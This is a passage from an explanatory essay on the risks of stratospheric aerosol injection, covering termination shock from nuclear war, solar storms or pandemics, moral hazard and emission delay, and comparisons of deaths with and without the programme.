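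Tang and Kemp cite a model that put the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 per cent a year, which comes to 36 per cent over 50 years. The figure deserves little confidence, because no such war has happened and the rate had to be estimated from near misses and assumptions about how leaders would behave. It also leaves out deliberate wars and wars between other countries, including any that began over SAI itself. But some nuclear wars would leave enough aircraft elsewhere to continue the programme.

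### Solar storms

The Carrington Event of 1859, the benchmark for extreme space weather, was a burst of charged particles and magnetic field from the Sun that struck the Earth. A storm of that size today would probably cause widespread power failures for months and perhaps years. Radiation would limit flights, especially at high altitudes and near the poles, and satellites used for navigation and monitoring could fail. The main burst could arrive less than a day after leaving the Sun, too soon for operators to do much.

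A solar storm is the disaster that SAI could most plausibly push above Tang and Kemp's threshold. The storm would kill few people directly, but it would hit many countries at once, including those with backup fleets. Tang and Kemp conclude that termination shock would be highly likely if the masked warming were large.

That goes beyond the evidence, since they found no study of how a solar storm would affect an SAI programme. Radiation would fade within days, and many aircraft would still be able to fly. The outcome would depend on whether airfields could get fuel, sulfur and power again within about a year. Governments might put hospitals and water supplies first, but airfields can run on generators, and some countries would probably restore their grids much sooner than others.

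Estimates of how often such storms happen vary so widely that they are almost useless for planning. Tang and Kemp cite probabilities from 0.46 to 20.3 per cent for the next decade or so, which become about 2 and 68 per cent over 50 years. The estimates extrapolate from records of smaller storms to sizes that scientists have rarely observed, so small differences in method produce very different answers. The chance that a storm would ground every fleet for two years must also be lower than the chance of a storm.

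### Pandemics

A pandemic could leave too few people to run the aircraft and power stations, even though the equipment would be intact. COVID-19 was nowhere near severe enough to do this. A programme that flew 660 missions a day would need thousands of pilots, mechanics and suppliers, but a government that considered the work essential could protect them as it protects soldiers. Flights would probably stop for more than a year only if a disease killed or incapacitated a large part of the workforce in every country capable of deployment.

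Tang and Kemp are less optimistic, because governments competed for vaccines during COVID-19 instead of cooperating. They also speculate that SAI could make pandemics more likely by changing where diseases spread among people and animals, though warming would do this too. They give no probability for a pandemic severe enough to stop SAI. The historical record is a poor guide to that probability because of advances in biotechnology, which Baum and colleagues mention as a growing source of danger.

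### When an interruption would become a catastrophe

Nobody has estimated how many people termination shock would kill, but crop yields give a rough idea. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2017) estimated that each degree of warming cuts world yields by about 7 per cent for maize, 6 per cent for wheat, and 3 per cent for rice and soy, if farmers do not adapt. On those figures, the rebound would have the following effect on yields over ten years:

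| Masked warming | Rebound in ten years | Loss of yield, from rice and soy to maize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C | 0.2°C | 1–2% |
| 1°C | 0.8°C | 2–6% |
| 3°C | 2.3°C | 7–17% |

A world with working trade, fertiliser and plant breeders could probably absorb the loss in the middle row, though with great hardship in poor countries. The losses in the bottom row start at about the level in the smallest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled, which left 250 million people without food. They assumed that food trade had stopped. If trade continued and the loss built up over a decade, far fewer people would starve. But the figures are based on damage rising steadily with temperature, and it may rise faster when heatwaves hit several grain-growing regions in the same year.

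An interruption would therefore be most likely to kill 800 million people if SAI was masking about 3°C or more, the stop lasted several years, and an earlier disaster had already damaged farming and trade. Any event that stopped SAI everywhere for that long, except possibly a solar storm, would probably already be a global catastrophe. Losing SAI would mainly increase the death toll and make recovery less certain.

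The risk depends on how long the programme lasts as well as how thick the aerosol layer is. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 0.2 per cent chance of a shock that stops every fleet for several years. Phasing out 1°C of cooling over 50 years would carry about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such shock. Phasing out 3°C at the same pace would take 150 years and raise the chance to about 26 per cent. A faster phase-out would shorten the exposure to shocks but make the planned warming more harmful. Removing carbon dioxide from the air would ease this trade-off by shrinking the masked warming as the flights tapered off.

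Limiting how much SAI cools the planet is the most reliable protection against the effects of a sudden stop, because it works whatever causes the stop and requires no action from survivors. A programme masking 0.3°C of warming would add only about 0.2°C of warming in the first decade after a collapse. However, a smaller programme also prevents less warming while it runs, and Tang and Kemp warn that a later government could expand it.

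Backups would help most against regional disasters. To survive a solar storm or a nuclear war, they would need protected electronics, their own power and perhaps a year's stock of sulfur (6 million tonnes for each degree of cooling). If survivors could restart even half the missions, they would roughly halve the rebound and could then taper off over decades.

But spreading the aircraft among several countries would also give each of them the ability to deploy SAI alone or to add more cooling than the others wanted. A single fleet under joint control would avoid that danger, but one disaster could destroy it more easily. Parker and Irvine propose an agreement among a few powerful states that each keep spare capacity, which assumes that those states will keep trusting one another for as long as the programme lasts.

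## Would it weaken efforts to cut emissions?

If the prospect of SRM led governments to cut emissions more slowly, SAI would have to mask more warming, and interrupting it would be more dangerous. This worry about moral hazard is probably the most common objection to SRM.

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, give the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and so takes less care to lock up at night. The economist Gernot Wagner calls the term a misnomer in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, because the worry is that one response to climate change will crowd out another. In his book *Geoengineering* he prefers "mitigation deterrence", where "mitigation" means cutting emissions.

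People often run three claims together under these names:

- Members of the public who hear about SRM will worry less about climate change and support weaker policies.
- Governments and companies will use SRM to justify delays that they wanted anyway.
- If SRM really would reduce the damage from warming, it would be reasonable to cut emissions somewhat more slowly.

Most experiments have tested only the claim about the public. Voters could stay committed to cutting emissions while an oil company used SRM to argue against a carbon tax. Slower cuts could also be reasonable even if nobody was complacent or dishonest.

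### When weaker cuts would do harm

The philosopher David Morrow noticed that most writers had asked whether research on SRM would reduce emission cuts, but few had asked why that would be bad. In *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, Morrow (2014) argued that SRM might justify somewhat smaller emission cuts if it promised to be effective enough. The harm comes when the cuts shrink so much, or in such a badly planned way, that the world ends up worse off than it would have been without the research.

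Halstead uses this framework to assess SAI. Reduced effort to cut emissions might be justified, or it might be a mistake that does less harm than SRM does good. It counts against SRM as a whole only if it is a mistake that does more harm than SRM does good.

Whether weaker emission cuts would leave people worse off depends partly on how likely states are to use SRM. Suppose that warming would peak at 2.5°C without SRM, that SRM could mask 1°C of it, and that damage rises with the square of the warming, as many economic models assume. The damage without SRM is then 2.5², or 6.25 units. If the prospect of SRM weakens emission cuts enough to add 0.2°C, people face 1.7°C (2.89 units) if states use SRM and 2.7°C (7.29 units) if they never do. Expected damage is then lower than 6.25 units only if the chance of use is above about 24 per cent.

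| Extra warming from weaker cuts | Warming if states use SRM | Warming if they never do | Chance of use needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2°C | 1.7°C | 2.7°C | 24% |
| 0.5°C | 2.0°C | 3.0°C | 55% |
| 1.0°C | 2.5°C | 3.5°C | 100% |

Side effects and the risk of a sudden stop would raise these figures, and the money saved by cutting emissions more slowly would lower them. The worst outcome is that states relax their efforts to cut emissions because they expect to use solar radiation management, then find they can't use it because its side effects are unacceptable or they can't agree on it.

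### Why economic models recommend slower cuts

Reports on SRM routinely say that it is no substitute for cutting emissions. The US National Academies wrote in 2021 that it does not make cuts any less urgent. But according to *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction* (Clark, 2025), common arguments for SRM imply that it does. If SRM is worth using because it lowers the cost of climate change, and a slow move away from fossil fuels is cheaper than a fast one, then the cheapest policy is to use SRM and also slow down. Power stations could run to the end of their working lives, and people in coal towns would have longer to find other work. The argument that SRM would help the poorest people supports the same conclusion, because they also benefit from steel, cement and shipping, which still emit a lot of carbon.

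Since the early 1990s, integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified economy with a simplified climate to find the best or cheapest policy, have produced smaller emissions cuts when SRM is an option. In one by Heutel and colleagues, which Clark cites, the option of SRM raises peak carbon in the air from about 1,780 to 1,850 billion tonnes. The extra 70 billion tonnes of carbon equals about 257 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Because only about 45 per cent of emissions stay in the air, people would emit nearly 600 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide in total, about 15 years of emissions at today's rate.

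Economists who build these models can still say sincerely that SRM should not delay emission cuts, meaning that it should not delay them more than is best in a world with SRM. Clark thinks most people mean something stricter, that cuts should go at the pace that would be right without SRM. Hardly anyone defends giving up on cuts altogether, though Alan Carlin, a former economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argued in 2007 that SRM would allow fossil fuel use to keep growing.

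Clark's own objection to slower cuts is that later generations would have to keep SAI running until they had removed the extra carbon dioxide. She compares this to an addiction, with termination shock as the withdrawal. Filtering 30 billion tonnes a year from the air with machines would take about 300 exajoules of energy a year, more than half of what the world now uses. At that rate, removing the extra 600 billion tonnes would take 20 years. Her argument is against using SRM as a reason to emit more, and she does not claim that it rules out SRM itself.

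The models' results are also only as reliable as their assumptions about SRM. They typically assume one benevolent decision-maker and leave out most of the uncertainty about side effects. A planner who knew that SRM was safe and permanent would rightly cut emissions more slowly, but no government is in that position.

### Do people relax when they hear about SRM?

In the earliest experimental test with real money, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to buy carbon offsets, after telling some of them about SAI. Those told about SAI paid more on average, apparently because they saw it as a threat. In an American survey by Todd Cherry and colleagues (2021), information about SRM raised support for a carbon tax among people with egalitarian or communitarian views and made no clear difference to others. Researchers call this a "clarion call" effect,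 in which people infer that climate change must be bad if scientists are seriously considering spraying acid into the sky.

Later, larger studies have mostly found no effect in either direction. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, found that reading about SRM had no significant effect on what 2,284 Americans said or did, including donating to climate charities and clicking on petitions. A test on about 340,000 Facebook users found that mentioning SRM in a climate group's appeals made little difference, except when the message or messenger was extreme.

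In the most careful recent survey, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,509 Americans to read about SAI, cutting emissions, both, or neither. The text on SAI described its risks and benefits. Everyone then rated eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and subsidies for renewable energy.

People who read both messages supported the policies 0.053 standard deviations more than those who read neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An effect that size would move an average person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The margin of error was about 0.06 either way, so a meaningful fall in support is unlikely. Information about SAI did make people 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, and 0.2 standard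 deviations more inclined to think that failing to cut now would mean using unproven and harmful technologies later.

Antoan and colleagues also found that the German study and the 2021 American survey adjusted their results for answers people gave after reading about SRM, which can bias an experiment. The evidence that learning about SRM increases support for cutting emissions is therefore weaker than it looked a few years ago, but there is now stronger evidence that it doesn't greatly reduce that support.

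In one clear exception, Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that support for emission cuts fell among Americans shown a very optimistic account, which suggested that SAI would leave little else to do about climate change. A more moderate description in the same study had no such effect. Scientists today describe SAI cautiously, but a company selling it or a politician looking for an easy answer might not.

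### Games with a climate to lose

Surveys test people individually, so they miss how countries react to one another. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) reports a game played by 120 students in groups of three. Each player received 100 tokens a round and could invest some to protect the whole group from a coming loss. Half of the sessions added a second stage in which any player could deploy SRM for free. The highest level anyone chose applied to everyone, and each player had a different ideal level.

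Over the first five rounds, before SRM was available, players in both versions of the game invested about 48 tokens in protection. Cooperation usually decays in games like this, and over the next ten rounds investment averaged 32.6 tokens in the version without SRM. With SRM it averaged 41.0, about a quarter more. Groups deployed 25 per cent more SRM than was best for the group, and in four cases out of five the player who wanted the most had set the level. The researchers suggest that players invested more in protection to limit how much SRM such a "free driver" would deploy.

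In that game, players knew exactly what SRM would do. *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) made it a gamble. If it worked, the group lost nothing, but if it failed, everybody lost all their remaining tokens. Players knew the chance of success, which was 90, 50, 30 or 10 per cent. They invested more in protection than players in a game without SRM, except when success was 90 per cent likely, when there was no significant increase. Standard theory had predicted that they would stop investing when the odds were good.

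That exception fits what Raimi and colleagues found. The alarm that leads people to support emission cuts seems to depend on SRM looking dangerous. If research showed that SAI was fairly safe, or a seller persuaded people that it was, that alarm would probably fade, and studies of today's wary public could not show what reaction would replace it.

*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) describes a game in which one player in each group acted as policymaker and chose whether to use geoengineering, which could fail but could do no harm. The other players decided how much to contribute to preventing the disaster. They did not contribute less when geoengineering was available, but policymakers expected them to, and this expectation discouraged policymakers from using it. Fear of moral hazard can therefore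 discourage policymakers from using something that could only help. In the real world, where SRM could do harm, the same caution might be wise.

### What governments and companies might do

None of these experiments included finance ministers, oil companies or lobbyists. In an online exchange with the climate scientist Mike MacCracken (2025), Olaf Corry called it "a huge leap" to conclude from the survey by Antoan and colleagues that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research. That conclusion assumes that public opinion decides whether SRM weakens emission cuts, but ministries, industries and legislators negotiate most climate policy, and few voters follow the details.

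The students in Cherry's first game earned about $21 each. A coal company that faces the loss of its mines has far more reason than they did to look for an argument against emissions cuts, and it can repeat that argument for years. An experiment based on one page of text cannot measure the effect of years of such arguments.

Politicians have already argued for SRM as an alternative to cutting emissions. Wagner's *Geoengineering* describes how Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the US House, promoted a cheap technical fix in a 2008 article while Congress was fighting over a climate bill. The bill failed, but Congress has rejected climate bills before and since in debates that hardly mentioned SRM, so the article may have made no difference. In The Ecologist's *Weaponising solar geoengineering*, Corry suggests that figures such as Donald Trump or Elon Musk could be tempted to present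 SRM as the solution by treating climate change as only a temperature problem. Frank Biermann, a political scientist who campaigns for a ban on SRM, warns in the same article that more research could delay or derail emission cuts.

Duncan McLaren's *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management* (2016) explains how SRM could delay emission cuts without anyone intending it. Models designed only to meet a temperature target treat SRM and emission cuts as interchangeable, so they favour SRM, which is cheaper. Advice based on these models leaves out aims they do not include, such as fairness between countries. Governments can then adopt a plan that meets the target on paper, and industries that gain from delay can cite it as evidence that slower cuts are safe.

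Carbon removal is the best precedent. By the mid-2010s, most model scenarios that kept warming below 2°C relied on power stations that would burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide. Modellers chose the method because it was cheap in their calculations, though almost no such power stations existed. McLaren and Nils Markusson argued in 2020 that this was one of a series of technological promises, going back to the 1990s, that let governments keep ambitious targets while putting off the work of meeting them. Emissions continued to rise, and industrial methods still remove very little carbon dioxide. Nobody can show that governments would have cut emissions faster without the promise, since they were also slow before anyone made it. But the case shows that a technology can enter official plans on the basis of models long before it works.

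So far, governments have not counted SRM towards their climate targets. In the United States, some of the states most hostile to climate policy are also passing laws against SRM, which makes it a less convenient excuse there for not cutting emissions than critics feared. This could change quickly if a large country began an SRM programme or a company offered a finished system.

Halstead thought in 2018 that it was extremely unclear whether SAI would reduce the will to cut emissions. In a later article, *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research*, he called moral hazard a genuine risk and a reason not to do research. Both positions are defensible because there is so little evidence about how governments would behave.

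### What investors might already expect

SRM could affect emissions even if no politician mentioned it, because the value of a coal mine or a solar farm depends on what investors expect to happen decades from now. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) uses an economic model to study this effect. A put is a contract that lets its holder sell an asset at a fixed price however far the market falls, and SRM would similarly cap the damage from warming.

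In the main scenario, a country vulnerable to heat triggers deployment when warming reaches 2°C, and SRM then holds the temperature there. Merely expecting this raises the value of fossil fuel companies today by 6.5 per cent and lowers the best carbon tax by 3.4 per cent, from about $70 to $68 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If SRM instead held warming at 1.5°C, the tax would fall by about 29 per cent and the companies' value would rise by about 30 per cent.

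The risk of a sudden stop eventually reverses the effect. Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5 per cent chance each year that SRM ends for good. As the masked warming grows, each extra tonne of carbon dioxide makes that event worse, so the best carbon tax starts to climb. It exceeds the best tax without SRM when carbon dioxide reaches about 665 parts per million, against 427 today. By their formula, SRM would then be masking almost 0.9°C. At the current rise of about 2.5 parts per million a year, that is nearly a century away. A government that took the risk seriously would want slower cuts because of SRM for a long time before it wanted faster ones.

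The model also includes two possible inventions, cheap clean energy and cheap carbon removal, which arrive sooner when their expected profits are larger. SRM lowers those expected profits at first, but the average wait for cheap carbon removal increases only from 49 to 50 years.

These results come from a model whose inputs the researchers chose, and they accept that several of the most important inputs are poorly known. The researchers suggest that expectations of SRM may help explain the high value of fossil fuel shares, but they do not test whether investors have such expectations. The model also assumes that the whole world charges the ideal carbon tax. Most emissions today face no carbon price, so a 3 per cent fall in the ideal tax might not change what governments do.

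### How much delay would make an interruption catastrophic?

People now emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. If SRM led the world to keep emissions at today's level for ten more years before starting the same decline it would otherwise have begun now, that would add 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and about 0.18°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.11 to 0.25°C. SAI would have to mask this extra warming too.

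The formula in Hartzmark and Shue's model gives nearly the same answer. If 45 per cent of the 400 billion tonnes stays in the air, the concentration rises by 23 parts per million and the temperature by 0.17°C.

Longer delays have proportionally larger effects. The last column below uses the earlier estimate that 76 per cent of the masked warming would return within ten years of a sudden stop.

| Extra years at today's emissions | Extra carbon dioxide | Extra warming to mask | Rebound ten years after a stop |
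|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 billion tonnes | 0.18°C | 0.14°C |
| 25 | 1,000 billion tonnes | 0.45°C | 0.3°C |
| 50 | 2,000 billion tonnes | 0.9°C | 0.7°C |
| 100 | 4,000 billion tonnes | 1.8°C | 1.4°C |
| 165 | 6,600 billion tonnes | 3.0°C | 2.3°C |

A sudden stop would be most likely to kill 800 million people if SAI was masking about 3°C of warming. Delay in cutting emissions would take about 165 years to add that much warming on its own, and the emissions over that time would exceed the roughly 3,500 billion tonnes in the world's known reserves of coal, oil and gas. The 15 years of extra emissions that Clark derives from Heutel's model would add less than 0.3°C.

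Under current policies, warming may peak at about 3.1°C. If SAI held warming at 1.5°C, it would mask 1.6°C even without any moral hazard. Ten more years of emissions would raise that to about 1.8°C, and masking 3°C would take nearly 80 extra years. For that to happen, the prospect of SRM would have to stall the whole energy transition for most of a century, which seems unlikely now that solar power is often the cheapest source of new electricity.

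A short delay in cutting emissions matters more when SAI is already masking a lot of warming. Hartzmark and Shue assume that the permanent economic loss from a sudden stop rises with the masked warming to the power of 2.5. On their figures, ten extra years of emissions would increase the loss from 0.9 to 1.9 per cent of output if SAI was already masking 0.5°C, and from about 13 to 17 per cent if it was masking 1.5°C. They chose the curve to be pessimistic, and nobody has measured it, but most researchers would expect the damage to grow faster than the masked warming.

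Delaying emissions cuts would also prolong the period of danger. Each ten years of extra emissions would add about nine years to an SAI phase-out at 0.2°C per decade. With the illustrative 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a shock that grounds every fleet, those nine years would add nearly 2 percentage points to the chance of an interruption.

The operators' target temperature could matter far more than any of this. If they restored the pre-industrial climate instead of holding warming at 1.5°C, they would mask another 1.5°C of warming, about as much as 83 years of emissions at today's rate would cause. Moral hazard is therefore most dangerous when governments that have stopped worrying about emissions also want to return the planet to its pre-industrial temperature.

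## How does the danger compare with that of the warming it would offset?

A government considering SAI would be choosing between two risky worlds. Both have the same greenhouse gases in the air, but in one of them a sulfate layer masks part of the warming. How SAI compares depends on which climate is used as the baseline.

The planet is now about 1.4°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. A programme that held warming at 1.5°C would seem almost entirely harmful compared with today, because it would alter rainfall, slow the recovery of the ozone layer and create the risk of a sudden stop, while leaving the temperature roughly where it is. But if warming would otherwise reach 3°C, the same programme would prevent 1.5°C of it.

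A world that stayed below 1.5°C through emission cuts alone is no longer available as a baseline, though many people would prefer it. In *Limiting Overshoot*, published in September 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) called staying below 1.5°C impossible, having previously called it unlikely, according to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*. According to UNEP figures reported by Argus Media, current policies would lead to 2.6°C of warming by 2100, below the 3.1°C peak the Royal Society cited a year earlier. Warming would peak at about 1.8°C if every country carried out its climate plans and met its net-zero targets. Most scenarios exceed 2°C, and a return to 1.5°C is uncertain, as The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) reports.

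Removing carbon dioxide from the air would cool the planet only slowly. SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on “Inevitable” Overshoot of 1.5°C* quotes UNEP's judgement that even optimistic growth in removal would lower temperatures by at most a few tenths of a degree this century. If fossil fuel emissions and deforestation both stopped today, a hundred years of planting and managing forests would lower the temperature by 0.1°C.

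The realistic comparison is therefore between 1.5°C with SAI and 1.8°C to 2.6°C or more without it. In a hotter world, SAI could prevent more harm, but it would also be more dangerous because it would have to mask more warming. Holding warming at 1.5°C would mask 0.3°C in a world that would otherwise reach 1.8°C, and about 0.2°C would return within ten years of a sudden stop. In a world that would otherwise reach 2.6°C, it would mask 1.1°C, and about 0.8°C would return in the same period.

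### How much existential risk would SAI remove?

In 2018, Halstead estimated that SAI would eliminate the environmental existential risks of climate change, which he put at somewhere between less than 1 per cent and 3.5 per cent. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. That is a much narrower category than global catastrophic risk, so warming should be more likely to cause a global catastrophe than an existential one.

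Later climate research has mostly lowered the figure. Much of the extreme risk comes from the possibility that the climate is unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change allowed up to a 10 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C. In 2021 it gave at least a 90 per cent chance that the warming would be between 2 and 5°C. SRM360 notes that the new emissions scenarios for the panel's next reports also have a cooler worst case than the old ones, although their best case is hotter. In a 2022 report on climate change, Halstead himself struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of 1 per cent.

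Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in the same year that researchers had neglected the worst cases, in which warming combines with famine, war and disease. Those indirect risks are much harder to quantify, so a low estimate of the direct risk does not show that the total risk is low.

The claim that SAI would eliminate the risk holds only while the flights continue. If warming were heading for 4.5°C and SAI held it at 1.5°C, SAI would be masking 3°C of warming. A sudden stop at roughly that level of masking could kill hundreds of millions of people.

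Whether SAI would reduce expected deaths depends on the chance of a long interruption and on how much deadlier the rebound would be than slow warming. As a rough illustration, if the yearly chance of a shock that grounds every fleet were 0.2 per cent, phasing out 3°C of cooling over 150 years would carry about a 26 per cent chance of a long interruption. Leaving other side effects aside, SAI would then reduce expected deaths unless the rebound killed at least about four times as many people as the same warming would if it arrived slowly. That is conceivable, because the rebound would take only a decade or two and would strike people who had just suffered another disaster. If SAI masked only 1°C and the phase-out took 50 years, the chance of an interruption would be about 10 per cent, and the rebound would have to be about ten times as deadly as slow warming to outweigh the benefit.

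### Deaths from heat, cold and pollution

A comparison should also include the deaths that warming causes every year, even without a catastrophe. Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, compared the deaths that cooling would prevent with those that sulfate would cause.

Researchers doubled carbon dioxide in a climate model with a grid of about 50 kilometres, and the simulated planet warmed by 2.5°C. Dimming the sun by 1.7 per cent then offset 2.2°C of that warming. To estimate deaths, they took an earlier statistical analysis of how death rates in 40 countries rise on hot and cold days and applied it to 24,378 regions, each about the size of an American county. They assumed a population of 11.7 billion in 2080 and allowed for people growing richer and adapting to their new climate.

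Harding and colleagues estimated that each degree of cooling would prevent about 4 deaths per 100,000 people a year, or more than 400,000 deaths worldwide. The 90 per cent range runs from 1.2 million extra deaths to 2.7 million fewer, partly because cold kills people too. A degree of cooling would reduce Delhi's yearly death rate by 4 per 100,000 but raise Boston's by 14. About 65 per cent of the world's people live where the death rate would fall, mostly in hot, poor places. If people neither grew richer nor adapted, cooling would save about five times as many lives. The study found no evidence that SRM would save fewer lives than emission cuts that gave the same cooling.

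Harding and colleagues took their figure for the harm from a 2018 study by Eastham and colleagues, which estimated that enough sulfate to cool the planet by 1°C would cause about 26,000 deaths a year through air pollution and extra ultraviolet light. After adjusting for population, Harding's team estimated that the cooling would save about 13 lives for every one lost. But when they allowed for the uncertainty in both estimates, they found only a 61 per cent probability that the benefits exceeded the harms.

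The ratio of 13 to 1 also depends heavily on where the cooling occurs. For the same global cooling, a uniformly dimmer sun cools the tropics more and the poles less than emission cuts would, and cooling saves the most lives in the tropics. When the team instead used simulations of aerosols injected at four latitudes to preserve the temperature difference between the equator and the poles, the benefit in the 2050s fell to 0.1 deaths prevented per 100,000 people for each degree of cooling. After subtracting the harm from sulfate, the programme caused 2 extra deaths per 100,000 in the 2040s and prevented 8 per 100,000 by the end of the century. An operator who cooled the poles more to protect ice might therefore save fewer people from the heat.

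The estimate of harm may be too high. Wang, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality impacts of stratospheric aerosol injections are likely small*, point out that Eastham's model used a fixed particle size and could not simulate how a cooler climate would change pollution. They used a model that simulates both particle size and the effects of cooling on pollution, and ran it ten times with SAI holding warming at 1.5°C. Deaths from air pollution were 0.4 per cent lower than without SAI, with runs ranging from 1.9 per cent lower to 1.5 per cent higher. There were fewer deaths from ground-level ozone but slightly more from fine particles, mainly because changes in rainfall affected natural particles such as dust. They did not estimate skin cancer deaths.

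On Harding's central estimate, 1°C of cooling maintained for 50 years would save about 20 million lives. That equals 2.5 per cent of the 800 million deaths at the bottom of Tang and Kemp's range, so an added 2.5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe would cancel the benefit. At the top of Harding's range, SAI would save 135 million lives, and a 17 per cent chance of the same catastrophe would cancel that benefit. Harding and colleagues did not count deaths from changes in harvests, from war or from a sudden stop, and they caution that a good ratio of benefits to harms cannot justify deployment by itself.

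### Climate tipping points

Warming could also cause damage that would outlast any SRM programme. It could push tipping elements, which are parts of the climate system such as ice sheets, past thresholds beyond which the change sustains itself. Supporters of SRM often argue that it could keep the planet away from these thresholds.

Futerman, Adhikari and colleagues (*The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements*, 2025) reviewed the evidence on how SRM would affect 15 tipping elements and similar processes. They concluded that SRM would probably at least partly weaken the forces pushing 9 of them towards tipping. For 4 they could not tell whether SRM would help or harm. They found none that SRM would make worse overall, but they did not rate the evidence as strong for any of the 15.

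Their judgements for some of the best-known elements are as follows:

| Element | Would SRM offset what drives it towards tipping? | Could SRM reverse tipping once it had begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | Partly or almost fully | Probably not |
| Antarctic ice sheet | Unknown | Probably not |
| Mountain glaciers | Partly or almost fully | Probably in part |
| Summer sea ice | Partly or almost fully | Probably, with enough local cooling |
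| Arctic permafrost | Almost fully | Probably not, for abrupt thaw |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | At least partly | Uncertain, perhaps in part |

SRM would do most for the parts of the climate system that depend on air temperature. Antarctica is harder to protect because warm, deep ocean water melts its ice from below, and SRM might do nothing about this or even make it worse. The Amazon rainforest depends on rainfall and on how much forest people clear. SRM could restore the temperature there without restoring the rain, so parts of the forest could be at greater risk even if the forest as a whole were not.

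These findings apply to a favourable case. Futerman and colleagues assumed a well-run peak-shaving programme that held warming at 1.5°C, and compared it with the same emissions and no SRM. A programme that ended before carbon dioxide had fallen might only postpone tipping. Some tipping elements are also more sensitive to how fast the planet warms than to how much, so the rapid warming after a sudden stop might tip some that slower warming would not.

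Several of the thresholds matter less for a global catastrophe than is often assumed, because the changes would be so slow. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects Greenland to lose nearly all its ice if warming stays between 3 and 5°C, but over several thousand years. That would flood many coastal cities, though people would have centuries to move. A shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, could do damage sooner. Harvard Magazine reports an estimate that a shutdown would cool Britain by about 9°C and ruin crops.

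Wake Smith argued in a Harvard Kennedy School talk, reported by the magazine, that developing SAI for the poles would be like buying a fire extinguisher. The review suggests a problem with that comparison, because an extinguisher is used after a fire starts, while SRM looks much better at preventing tipping than at reversing it. Since nobody can predict exactly when an element will tip, governments would probably have to start early and continue for a long time to protect the ice sheets, which would give a shock more time to stop the flights. Smith called polar SAI "a promising hypothesis, but not a proven remedy".

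### Milder likely outcomes, worse rare ones

These estimates are all relevant to the central claim of *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, that SAI would make the likely outcomes of climate change less severe and the unlikely ones much more severe. The table below illustrates this claim using only invented numbers.

| Outcome | Chance | Deaths with no SAI | Deaths with a thin layer | Deaths with a thick layer |
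|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 90% | 40 million | 30 million | 20 million |
| Bad | 9% | 200 million | 150 million | 100 million |
| Worst | 1% | 1,000 million | 1,100 million | 2,000 million |
| Expected deaths | | 64 million | 51.5 million | 47 million |

The expected deaths for each option are the sum of its possible death tolls, each multiplied by its probability. The thick layer has the fewest expected deaths, saving 17 million lives on average compared with no SAI. Someone following the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would still refuse SAI altogether, because the worst outcome is twice as deadly with a thick layer as without one.

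The two rules disagree because only one of them takes probability into account. If probability shifted from the likely outcome to the worst one, the thick layer would no longer have fewer expected deaths once the worst outcome's probability reached about 2.7 per cent. Nobody can estimate the real probability precisely enough to say whether it is above or below such a figure.

The worst-case rule avoids that difficulty but has others. It would reject the thick layer even if the chance of the worst outcome were one in a billion. Its result also depends on which outcomes people think to include. If someone added a disaster in which unmasked warming set off several tipping points and killed three billion people, the rule would switch to favouring SAI, however remote that disaster was. Tang and Kemp mention maximin as a way to decide under uncertainty, but doubt whether it suits this comparison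 and do not apply it. They conclude only that relying heavily on SAI seems imprudent for now.

Choosing a thin layer narrows the disagreement. In the table, it gives about three-quarters of the reduction in expected deaths and makes the worst outcome only a tenth worse. The real pattern may be similar, because the harm from a sudden stop rises disproportionately with the amount of warming that returns at once. The political difficulty is that later governments could thicken the layer.

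A study in Mexico led by Estrada Porrua used an economic model that includes both climate tipping points and political breakdown to work out when SRM would reduce climate risk. According to The Degrees Initiative's *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, it found that SRM would be worthwhile only with strong emission cuts, an extremely low chance of failure and a slow phase-out. Estrada Porrua's team doubts that the necessary governance would exist.

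Halstead assumed that reducing existential risk matters overwhelmingly more than anything else, a rule that differs from both of those in the table and that he admitted was controversial. On that view, the 20 million lives that cooling might save count for little beside a small change in the chance of extinction. He thought SAI would remove some risk from extreme warming but add a risk of war that nobody could measure well. He called the decision one of "deep uncertainty" or "complex cluelessness", philosophers' terms for choices where people lack usable probabilities or cannot tell how the good and bad effects balance.

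### Specialists who declined to answer

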